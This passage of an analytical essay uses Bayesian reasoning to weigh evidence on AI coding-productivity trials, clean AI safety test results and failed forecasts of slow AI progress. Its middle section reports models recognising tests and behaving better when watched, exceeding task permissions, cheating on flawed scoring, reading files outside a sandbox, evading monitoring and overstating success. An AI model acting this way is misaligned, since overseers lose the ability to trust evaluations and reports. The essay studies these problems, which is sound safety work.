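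Practice is the hardest of these to judge. Nearly all the developers had used language models before, but only 44 per cent had used Cursor. AI slowed those who had about as much as those who had not, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did work faster with AI, which suggested that the skill might take longer to learn. After publication, a second developer admitted to misreporting their experience, which was over 100 hours, and AI had slowed this person down. With both included, the apparent benefit of long practice fell to roughly zero, though two people are too few to show whether long practice helps.

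Ten of the 21 explanations that Becker and colleagues examined attribute the slowdown to the experiment itself. They found evidence against five of these and unclear evidence about the other five. They warned that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about any single explanation, but thought the experiment's design was unlikely to be the main cause of the slowdown.

### Dividing the blame

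People had good reason to believe T beforehand. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found that AI cut the time spent on a complex task by about 21 per cent in a trial of 96 Google engineers. The estimate was imprecise, and they warned that it might not hold for other tools or later dates. In another experiment, programmers with AI built a simple web server 56 per cent faster, but this was a self-contained exercise of a kind that had probably appeared often in AI models' training data.

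Suppose T has a prior of 0.9, A has a prior of 0.8, and the two are independent. Let r, the rivals' share, be 0.5. Dorling's formulas lower the odds of T from 9 to 3 and the odds of A from 4 to 0.2, so the posteriors are 0.75 for T and 0.17 for A.

r is much higher here than it was for the Moon because a slowdown is easy to explain if the tools were poor at this work. A developer has to write a prompt, wait for the answer, read it and often throw it away. In the recordings that METR analysed, developers allowed to use AI spent about 9 per cent of their time checking and cleaning up its output and another 4 per cent waiting for it.

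But r should not be 1. The developers were free to ignore AI, so if they had recognised that it was useless, they would have taken about as long as they did without it. Poor tools would slow them down only if they overrated the tools. Someone who doubted T might therefore reasonably have expected AI to make no difference.

| r | T after | A after |
|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 1/5 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
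| 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 4/5 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.29 |

With these priors, T remains more probable than not whatever r is, and A takes most of the blame. This result depends on starting with real doubts about the trial, which METR's checks should reduce. If a sound trial was certain to pass them and a flawed one had an even chance, passing raises A from 0.8 to 0.89 before we take the slowdown into account. With r at 0.5, the slowdown then lowers T to 0.64, the same as in the bottom row of the table. If A is 0.95 before the slowdown is considered, T falls to 0.46.

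It is harder for the outside experts than for most people to blame the trial, because before forecasting they read a detailed description of the design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI. An expert who then predicted that AI would save nearly 40 per cent of the developers' time cannot easily say afterwards that the projects were too large, or the developers too new to Cursor, for the benefit to appear.

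### Which programmers, and which projects?

Becker and colleagues stress that their result does not show that AI slows down most programmers. They thought AI might save a lot of time on a small new project or in unfamiliar code, whereas the developers in their trial knew their code unusually well. These facts about the developers and projects help explain why a narrow T was false. But if T is about programmers in general, the same facts are reasons to doubt A, which must now include the assumption that the people and projects in the trial were typical.

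The next table keeps T at 0.9 and r at 0.5 and changes only the scope of T. The priors for A are illustrative.

| Claim that AI tools save time | A before | T after | A after |
|---|---|---|---|
| For experienced developers on large, familiar projects in early 2025 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| For experienced open-source developers in early 2025 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| For most programmers in early 2025 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
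| For most programmers, including with later tools | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The trial hardly tested the two broad claims, so its result gives little reason to doubt them. But defending either of them does not defend the narrow claim, which is the one the experts and developers were forecasting.

A Bayesian reanalysis, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It treats METR's trial as one of many possible trials with different developers, projects and methods, and assumes that results vary across these trials about as much as they do across medical or economic trials. For the setting METR studied, the estimated slowdown shrinks by one or two percentage points. But the probability that AI slows programmers down on average across all such trials is only between 0.66 and 0.79.

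The reanalysis started by treating a slowdown and a speed-up as equally probable, so its final odds imply that the trial divided the odds of an average speed-up by between 2 and 4. Someone who had given an average speed-up a probability of 0.9 would lower it to between 0.70 and 0.82. How much trials differ can't be estimated from one trial, so the reanalysis uses a figure from other fields. It suggests that the true variation may be greater, in which case the result counts even less against the broad claim.

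### When developers would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data had become unreliable. The returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new developers took an estimated 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Bowley (2026) objected in *METR’s developer productivity research* to posts that presented the first estimate as proof of an 18 per cent gain.

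The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30 and 50 per cent said they held some tasks back. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, in case the coin flip meant doing them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

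A trial can miss most of the benefit of AI if developers withhold the tasks it would speed up most. If AI would save a developer 5 per cent of the time on eight tasks and 90 per cent on another two, the average saving is 22 per cent. If the developer withholds those two, the trial will measure a saving of only 5 per cent.

Other problems could affect the estimate. Some developers did not finish tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and then could not say how long the first task had taken. METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than its estimates, but considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

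In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing tasks could matter. Across the whole sample, AI saved about 6 per cent of the time. It saved 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour and 5 per cent on the rest, so the developers had some idea of which tasks suited it. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that these resembled the ones in the sample that benefited most. Under that assumption, the estimated saving rose to 20 per cent. This estimate is rough because nobody has data on the missing tasks, which could have benefited more than any that developers submitted.

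### Does the second trial discredit the first?

The second trial shows that this kind of experiment can miss savings, so the first one may have missed some too. Becker and colleagues had already said in 2025 that keen AI users might be missing from their sample, and one of their developers later said that they would probably not take part again because they were too keen to use AI.

But missing tasks cannot easily account for the first result. Although they can make an average saving look smaller, they do not explain why developers took longer on the tasks they did submit. Suppose all tasks take equally long without AI, and AI would have halved the time on every task that developers held back. Those tasks would have to make up more than a quarter of the total to cancel a 19 per cent slowdown on the rest. METR did not report withholding on that scale in the first trial, when the pay was three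 times as high. It attributes developers' later reluctance to submit tasks mainly to their higher expectations of AI.

The returning developers' results provide some evidence in favour of the first trial. The second trial used much the same design but suggested that AI saved them time, so the design does not inevitably make AI look slow. But by then the developers had better tools and months more practice. If the problem in early 2025 was lack of practice, they would have become faster even with the old tools. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the old tools to practised developers.

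A later speed-up was likely whether or not T was true of early 2025. Better tools would probably save time if the earlier ones already had, and rapid progress could soon have led to a speed-up even if they had not. If the probability of the later result was 0.8 given T and 0.6 given its falsehood, the probability of T, as a claim about early 2025, would rise only from 0.75 to 0.80. The newer result is much stronger evidence about the newer tools.

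People's memories of early 2025 are also weak evidence. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. But the developers in the first trial had also remembered a benefit, when the measured times showed a slowdown. METR's own staff, who knew about that mistake, reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey.

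### What later tools can do

The evidence that AI tools now save programmers time comes from several sources with different weaknesses. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI at different times. They found that both coding assistants and the more independent coding agents made programmers more productive. Not all of the gain reached the firms' output, because colleagues had to spend longer reviewing the code.

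The size of the gain is harder to establish. METR (2026) also analysed 5,305 records of its technical staff working with Claude Code, a coding agent. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and its estimates implied that seven people finished these tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast. These figures depend on the accuracy of the model's estimates and cover only tasks that people chose to give to the agent.

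Saving time on a task is also different from producing more value. A researcher may use AI to build an elaborate display of their data in an hour, but would never have spent a week building it without AI. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median answers about value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Kwa (2026) tried to account for this difference at Anthropic, where staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output if the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

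After the second trial, METR considered several new designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but even more might refuse to join. Giving everyone the same task would also prevent withholding.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot of the fixed-task design. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, so nobody had to give up AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two AI models, it doesn't measure how much time either one saves over working without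 AI.

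## Safety tests that found little misbehaviour

Some developers in METR's second trial held back the tasks on which AI would have helped them most, so the trial no longer measured their ordinary work. Safety tests of AI models have a similar weakness, because a model that detects a test may behave differently during it. When such a test finds little misbehaviour, people who predicted harm can blame the test rather than their theory.

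OpenAI reported such a result for GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Astra never did, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48 per cent of the time when it ran without OpenAI's production safeguards.

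Here T is the claim that a model has a specific harmful tendency, such as exceeding its permissions when a task is hard. A is the assumption that the test would reveal this tendency if the model had it, which requires the model to behave in the test much as it would in real use. E is the clean result. Luck is a poor explanation for a result like Astra's unless the test had very few runs. A model with Sol's rate of lapses would have about a 2 in a million chance of completing 20 independent runs without one. So anyone who thinks Astra's tendency is as strong as Sol's was must reject A.

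### Two explanations for good behaviour

A model that can tell a test from real use could behave well in one and badly in the other, even without planning to deceive anyone. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, separates two cases. In the first, which it calls fragility, the model has learned good behaviour only for situations that resemble tests. In the second, the model pursues different aims in different settings. The paper argues that if behaviour depends strategically on cues to testing, no finite set of behavioural tests can identify a model's real aims. The cues can be slight, such as a regular pattern in how testers write their prompts.

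But a well-behaved model would also produce a clean result, and would do so more reliably than a harmful one. A capable, well-behaved model will also recognise many tests, so recognition alone is not a sign of bad intentions. Test results alone cannot prove which explanation is correct, as in Dietrich and Honenberger's logical problem, but background knowledge can still favour one.

### When the theory predicts that the test will fail

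Newton's theory gives no reason to expect strong or weak tidal friction, so Dorling could treat T and A as independent. In a safety test, however, a harmful tendency can make A less likely, because a model inclined to deceive people may deceive its testers. The calculation should therefore use P(A|T), the probability that the test would expose a model that has the tendency, rather than the test's overall reliability.

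Suppose that T has a prior of 0.3 and that a clean result is certain unless T and A are both true. Strevens's short formula then gives these posteriors:

| P(A given T) | T after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 |

So people who disagree about how much a clean result should lower the odds on T disagree about P(A|T), which they can investigate.

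Assuming that T and A are independent can make a weak test look strong. Suppose T has a prior probability of 0.3, and a harmless model has a 0.95 chance of behaving in the test as it would in use, while a harmful one has only a 0.3 chance. The overall probability of A is then about 0.76. Someone who used that figure for P(A|T) would lower the probability of T from 0.3 to about 0.1, when the correct answer is 0.23.

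P(A|T) also depends on which tendency T describes. A model that cuts corners to finish a task will not necessarily hide it. Suppose the prior probability is 0.25 for careless tendencies like this one, which the test would expose 90 per cent of the time, and 0.05 for strategic deception, which it would expose 20 per cent of the time. A clean result lowers the probability of a careless tendency to 0.03 and that of T as a whole to 0.08. But it slightly raises the probability of strategic deception, from 0.050 to 0.052, because a strategic deceiver was a little more likely than the average model to pass. Strategic deception, which the test was worse at finding, now accounts for most of the probability of T.

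### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise tests. Researchers can check for it by asking the model whether it is in a test, but *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that the question may itself make the model suspect one. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about testing, though this misses any suspicion the model does not write down. A third option is to look at the model's internal activity.

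*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) took the last approach with six models, training simple classifiers to tell test prompts from real-use prompts by the models' internal activity. Given one prompt of each kind, the best classifier for each model identified the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar method on 15 models with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and found that awareness grew with size. These studies show that a model's internal activity contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but not that the model uses this information to decide what to do.

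Developers began to report the problem prominently in 2025. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low rates of deception in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but could not rule out that these rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025). Anthropic still judged the model safe, but took the finding as an urgent sign that it needed more realistic tests. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests, which gave the model chances to blackmail people and attempt murder. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model had often said it was in a test, and that Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency.

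Newer models still show this awareness. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. In its assessment of Claude Mythos 5 that month, Anthropic called rates of awareness "significant, and not always verbalized". Models from other developers recognise tests too. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, gave the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 a score of 60 per cent for evaluation awareness.

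To check whether a model recognises a test without saying so, Anthropic uses a tool that turns the model's internal activity into short English descriptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a simulated conversation in which a user became heavily dependent on the model for emotional support over many months. The model declined to make the user's major decisions and kept suggesting friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the tool's output described the conversation as a graded exercise.

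According to the November card for Mythos 5.2, a judge model decided that evaluation awareness had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how behaviour changed, or in which direction.

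That objection is right, and it matters for A. The 43 per cent includes any choice that awareness shaped, whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse. When Anthropic examined transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1, it found some in which the model silently treated the situation as a test and behaved well. In others, the model thought the situation was fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Estimating P(A|T) requires knowing how often awareness would hide a harmful tendency.

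### What happens when researchers change the awareness

Anthropic tried to find out whether awareness of being tested was improving Sonnet 4.5's results. Its researchers identified patterns of internal activity that had grown stronger during alignment training, then suppressed some of them while the model took the tests, a technique called steering. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that suppressing a pattern associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing much less and misbehave more. This suggests that awareness had been improving the results. However, a model that is worse at noticing suspicious content might also be worse at noticing a harmful request, so reduced awareness of testing may not fully explain the increase in misbehaviour.

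Steering can also fail by leaving the awareness in place. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model with a planted marker, a signal in its output that tracks whether it thinks it is in a test. Telling the model that it was in a test made the marker more frequent, and telling it that it was not almost eliminated the marker. Steering worked less well than these statements. An experiment that uses steering to check A therefore has its own auxiliary assumption, that the steering removed the awareness. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, either the behaviour does not depend on awareness or that assumption is false.

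Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how models behave in tests and in real use at OpenAI. They studied long tasks in which a model meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models made the safe choice less often in tests than in comparable real situations. People who distrust clean test results would expect models to make the safe choice more often in tests.

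Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that the task was a test made no significant difference. Naming a purpose for the test made a large difference, and the right purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a wrong one. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly also had the largest gaps between tests and real use. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also distinguishes between models' suspicions according to what they think the user is testing, and finds that a model is more likely to comply with a request when it suspects a test of its capabilities. A safety test may therefore make a model look worse than it is if the model mistakes it for a capability test. If later models guess the purpose correctly more often, the same test could start to make them look better than they are.

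Some evidence suggests that this has begun. In November 2026, peralice gave two Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). When the prompt said that the task measured behaviour, Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The writer calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on a more ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, although it had almost never cheated on most of the tasks designed as traps.

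A test can still be informative if detecting it makes a model cheat a fifth as often. Suppose a model cheats 34 per cent of the time in use but only 7 per cent of the time when it detects that it is being tested. In 20 independent runs of an obvious test, it would have a 77 per cent chance of cheating at least once. If T has a prior of 0.3, 20 runs without cheating lower it to 0.09. With only five runs, the chance of catching the model is 30 per cent, and a clean result lowers T to 0.23. Repetition helps here because the model still sometimes cheats when it detects a test, so it would not help against a model that detected every test and never cheated in one.

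### What a clean result must count for

Concluding that a model is safe because it passed its tests is a mistake whenever P(A|T) is low. OpenAI's documents avoid this. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model. This is useful because a model can learn to handle a familiar test without losing the tendency the test is meant to detect.

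A clean result can still be evidence when the model knew it was being tested. By the no-free-confirmation lemma, it must lower the probability of T, at least slightly, if misbehaviour would have raised it. Anthropic had good reason not to rely on Haiku 4.5's performance in the blackmail tests, but anyone who would have treated blackmail in those tests as evidence of a harmful tendency has to treat its absence as some evidence against one.

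One response is to argue that misbehaviour in tests is not very informative either. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that models may misbehave because they think researchers want them to. Further training that made models more eager to please also made them better at spotting signs of a test. In one open model, steering towards sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering towards scheming did.

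Suppose that a harmful model would misbehave in a test 50 per cent of the time, and that a harmless but obliging one would do so 30 per cent of the time. A clean result then lowers the probability of T from 0.3 to 0.23, and misbehaviour raises it only to 0.42. If harmless models never misbehaved, a clean result would lower it to 0.18. Both outcomes are therefore weaker evidence when harmless models sometimes misbehave, as the lemma implies.

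Some people go further and treat a spotless record as a sign that the model is hiding something. The record supports that conclusion only if harmless models misbehave in the test more often than harmful ones. This can be true when T is narrow, as in the earlier example of strategic deception. But anyone who argues this way must also accept that misbehaviour would have been reassuring.

### What would make the test more trustworthy

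The most direct way to estimate P(A|T) is to test models in which T is known to be true. Developers can train a harmful tendency into a model and see whether testers who don't know about it find it. If testers found nine out of ten such tendencies, a P(A|T) of about 0.8 might be reasonable, and a clean result would lower the probability of T from 0.3 to 0.08. These models would have to be as good at recognising tests as the model under study. A planted tendency may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident, so a high success rate is better treated as an upper limit on P(A|T).

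Realistic settings help too, but only some kinds of suspicion make a test unrepresentative. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage research and found no sabotage. It also measured how often the models mentioned testing unprompted and how well they could identify a test when asked. The study argues that if a strange task makes a model suspicious, the same task will make it suspicious in real use, so the test is still representative. The test becomes unrepresentative when the suspicion comes from cues that exist only in the test, such as flaws in a simulated computer system. A count of every remark about testing therefore exaggerates the threat to A.

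A test must also cover the right situations often enough. Anthropic ran about 4,100 audit sessions on Mythos 5.1, based on about 2,100 scenarios. It warns that these included few very long tasks, few tasks involving several AI agents and little use of languages other than English. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of some behaviour in each session, there would be only a 2 per cent chance of never seeing it in 4,100 sessions. At 1 in 10,000, that would rise to 66 per cent, even if the model never suspected it was being tested. Anthropic accepts that no feasible number of sessions can measure the rarest behaviours well.

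Misbehaviour that tests are known to have missed is also evidence about A. In one of thousands of trials, an outside partner caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside the closed environment in which it was supposed to work. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, partly because the models had not tried to hide what they did. But it acknowledges that its own tests missed this and other recent cases that outside evaluators caught. Because of incidents in cybersecurity tests, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

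A developer can also have reasons to doubt T that do not depend on the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons for thinking that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely: the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to be adversarial, and the way Anthropic trained the models in question. Suppose the last three justify a prior of 0.05 for T. If P(A|T) is 0.3, a clean assessment lowers the probability of T only to 0.04. Almost all of the reassurance comes from the prior, so critics should examine the reasons for it at least as closely as the test.

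Evidence from real use avoids many of these difficulties. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. About 2 per cent contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2 per cent a severe case of overstating success. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Fable 5.1 and found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions, the separate responses that make up a session. These rates are closer than they look, because a session with 200 completions, each with a 0.01 per cent chance of such a lapse, would have about a 2 per cent chance of containing at least one. The two sets of results cover different models and behaviours, however, so neither can be used to confirm the other.

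Developers can use such records to improve their tests. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI turned the failures into new tests and found that progress on them led to safer behaviour in real use. This supports A for those tests more directly than any measure of awareness could. But real conversations are private, and outside evaluators generally cannot see them, as OpenAI notes in a separate post. The companies that built the models therefore hold most of the evidence outsiders would need to judge how far to trust a clean result.

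## Forecasts of slow AI progress that kept failing

A clean safety test is a single result, but forecasts of AI progress have been checked against many results since 2021, and in most cases forecasters expected too little progress. Many of them still think broadly capable AI is decades away.

T is the claim, which a sceptic might have made in 2022, that AI able to do nearly all professional desk work is at least 20 years away. A is the assumption that benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models, track progress towards that kind of general ability. If T and A are both true, benchmark scores should rise slowly. E is the observation that they rose fast.

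### What forecasters expected in 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI or other global risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting political and economic events. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" by 2060 and the median expert by 2046. To qualify, a system had to pass as human in a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn a difficult Atari game.

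Superforecasters also gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed, and a 20.5 per cent chance that he would say so by 2050. A prior of about 0.9 for T therefore describes their view fairly well, though their answers depended on how the question was worded. In a survey after the tournament, about 26 per cent of superforecasters thought AGI was at least as likely as not to arrive by 2070, but 38 per cent agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072.

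The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the short-range forecasts with the outcomes. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
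| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we multiply each group's four probabilities together, the results were about 65 times as probable on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. This assumes the four results were independent, but one cause, language models improving faster than expected, probably explains them all. If they count as a single surprise, the experts' advantage is closer to 3 to 1.

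The same forecasters were too optimistic about green energy. Superforecasters thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. General caution about technology therefore does not explain why they underestimated AI progress.

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best score on the MATH dataset a year later. The forecasters predicted 12.7 per cent, and the result was 50.3 per cent. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) notes that superforecasters in the first stage of the 2022 tournament gave only a 5 per cent chance that the score would pass 55 per cent by 2024. They had missed, perhaps for lack of time, that a model called Minerva had just raised the record from 7 to 50 per cent. By June 2023 the record was 69.6 per cent. In *AI Performance on MATH Dataset Before 2025*, Barnett (2021)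 had asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus what the record would be by January 2025, and the result was 94.8 per cent.

Some people did foresee the fast progress. Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were close on both the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and the combined forecast on Metaculus was slightly better.

### Later forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared another 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd had predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems, would be 32 per cent by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts. Models reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

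The largest error was about research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. In a later panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd's estimate was 7 per cent by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution that AI had found to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

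Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. One of their boldest forecasts is still unresolved. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027.

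Forecasters still give distant dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert's date was 2050, with a one in four chance of arrival by 2039, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. Together, the experts' answers imply a probability of roughly 0.75 for T.

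*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends forecasting tournaments on questions that resolve in six to 24 months, partly to learn whose longer-range forecasts deserve more weight. So far, there is little evidence that short-range accuracy is a good guide to this. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions settled so far had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, though many of those questions had nothing to do with AI.

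### Can the benchmarks take the blame?

A person who rejects A can expect scores to climb and still think that capable AI is far off. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the example of Ege Erdil, who has argued for timelines of several decades and disagrees with forecasters who have shorter timelines about what benchmarks mean. It also analyses a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close to the results. For FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 were about as accurate as the rest.

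There are good reasons to doubt A. Benchmark tasks are tidier than real work: RE-Bench, which tests models on machine learning research, gives quick feedback and seldom requires several jobs at once, whereas real research can involve millions of lines of code. METR's first trial also found that AI tools slowed programmers down while scores on coding tests were rising. People disagreed so much about what the existing measurements implied that METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) instead asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how hypothetical advances in AI would affect society.

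The lack of any large effect on GDP or employment is weaker evidence than it seems that high scores mean little. Todd, who took fast progress seriously, had also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while.

Revenue is harder for the sceptic to dismiss. The 421 respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have an annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that with a corrected figure most people would still have forecast no more than about $19 billion. Revenue doesn't refute T directly, because customers can pay for a tool that is far from replacing a professional, but it does suggest that the systems became more useful as their scores rose.

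Mathematics is the most direct test of A. Todd had thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. If so, models could have mastered the benchmark and still been little use in research. Instead, they solved open problems within months. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August, and that 6 per cent credited AI with a substantial research contribution. A has held up well in mathematics, but proofs are unusually easy to check, so it may not hold up as well in management or law.

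Superforecasters' own performance has become part of the dispute. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, its forecasting test. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. Anyone can check this complaint by giving superforecasters and models the same new questions.

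### How failures add up

Dorling's formula divides the odds of T by 1 + (r × the odds of A) after each failure. Suppose T starts with a probability of 0.9 and each failure involves a new auxiliary, independent of the others, with a prior of 0.6 (odds of 1.5). If the rivals' share, r, is 1/50, as Dorling assumed for the Moon, each failure multiplies the odds of T by 1/1.03, or about 0.97. If r is 1, each failure multiplies them by 1/2.5, or 0.4.

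| r | T after 1 failure | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 1/5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| 1/2 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.001 |

After one failure, the four probabilities are so close that the differences are easy to overlook. After five, someone in the top row has lost almost no confidence in T, while someone in the bottom row should have abandoned it. Even if no single failure was decisive, the failures together may be enough to make continued belief in T a mistake.

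A low r is hard to defend for AI. The rivals to T are views that capable AI would come sooner, and people who held them mostly expected test scores to rise quickly. But r is a little below 1, because someone could have expected capable AI to arrive suddenly through a new method, after years of poor test scores.

The failed forecasts for MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad also provide much less evidence than four independent failures would, because they all depend on the same assumption about benchmarks. The revenue forecasts rest partly on a different assumption, that customers buy AI roughly in proportion to what it can do. A third assumption concerns investment. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, superforecasters in 2022 expected spending on training AI models to grow by only about 6 to 11 per cent a year. Blaming that assumption weakens a sceptic's case,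 though, because slow growth in spending was itself a reason to expect capable AI late.

By this count there have been two or three fairly independent failures. With r at 0.8, two would lower the probability of T from 0.9 to 0.65, and three would lower it to 0.46. The expert panel's 0.75 is higher, but the experts may have other evidence for T that this calculation omits. A sceptic who is still at 0.9 would need such evidence to justify that figure.

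### Blaming the same assumption every time

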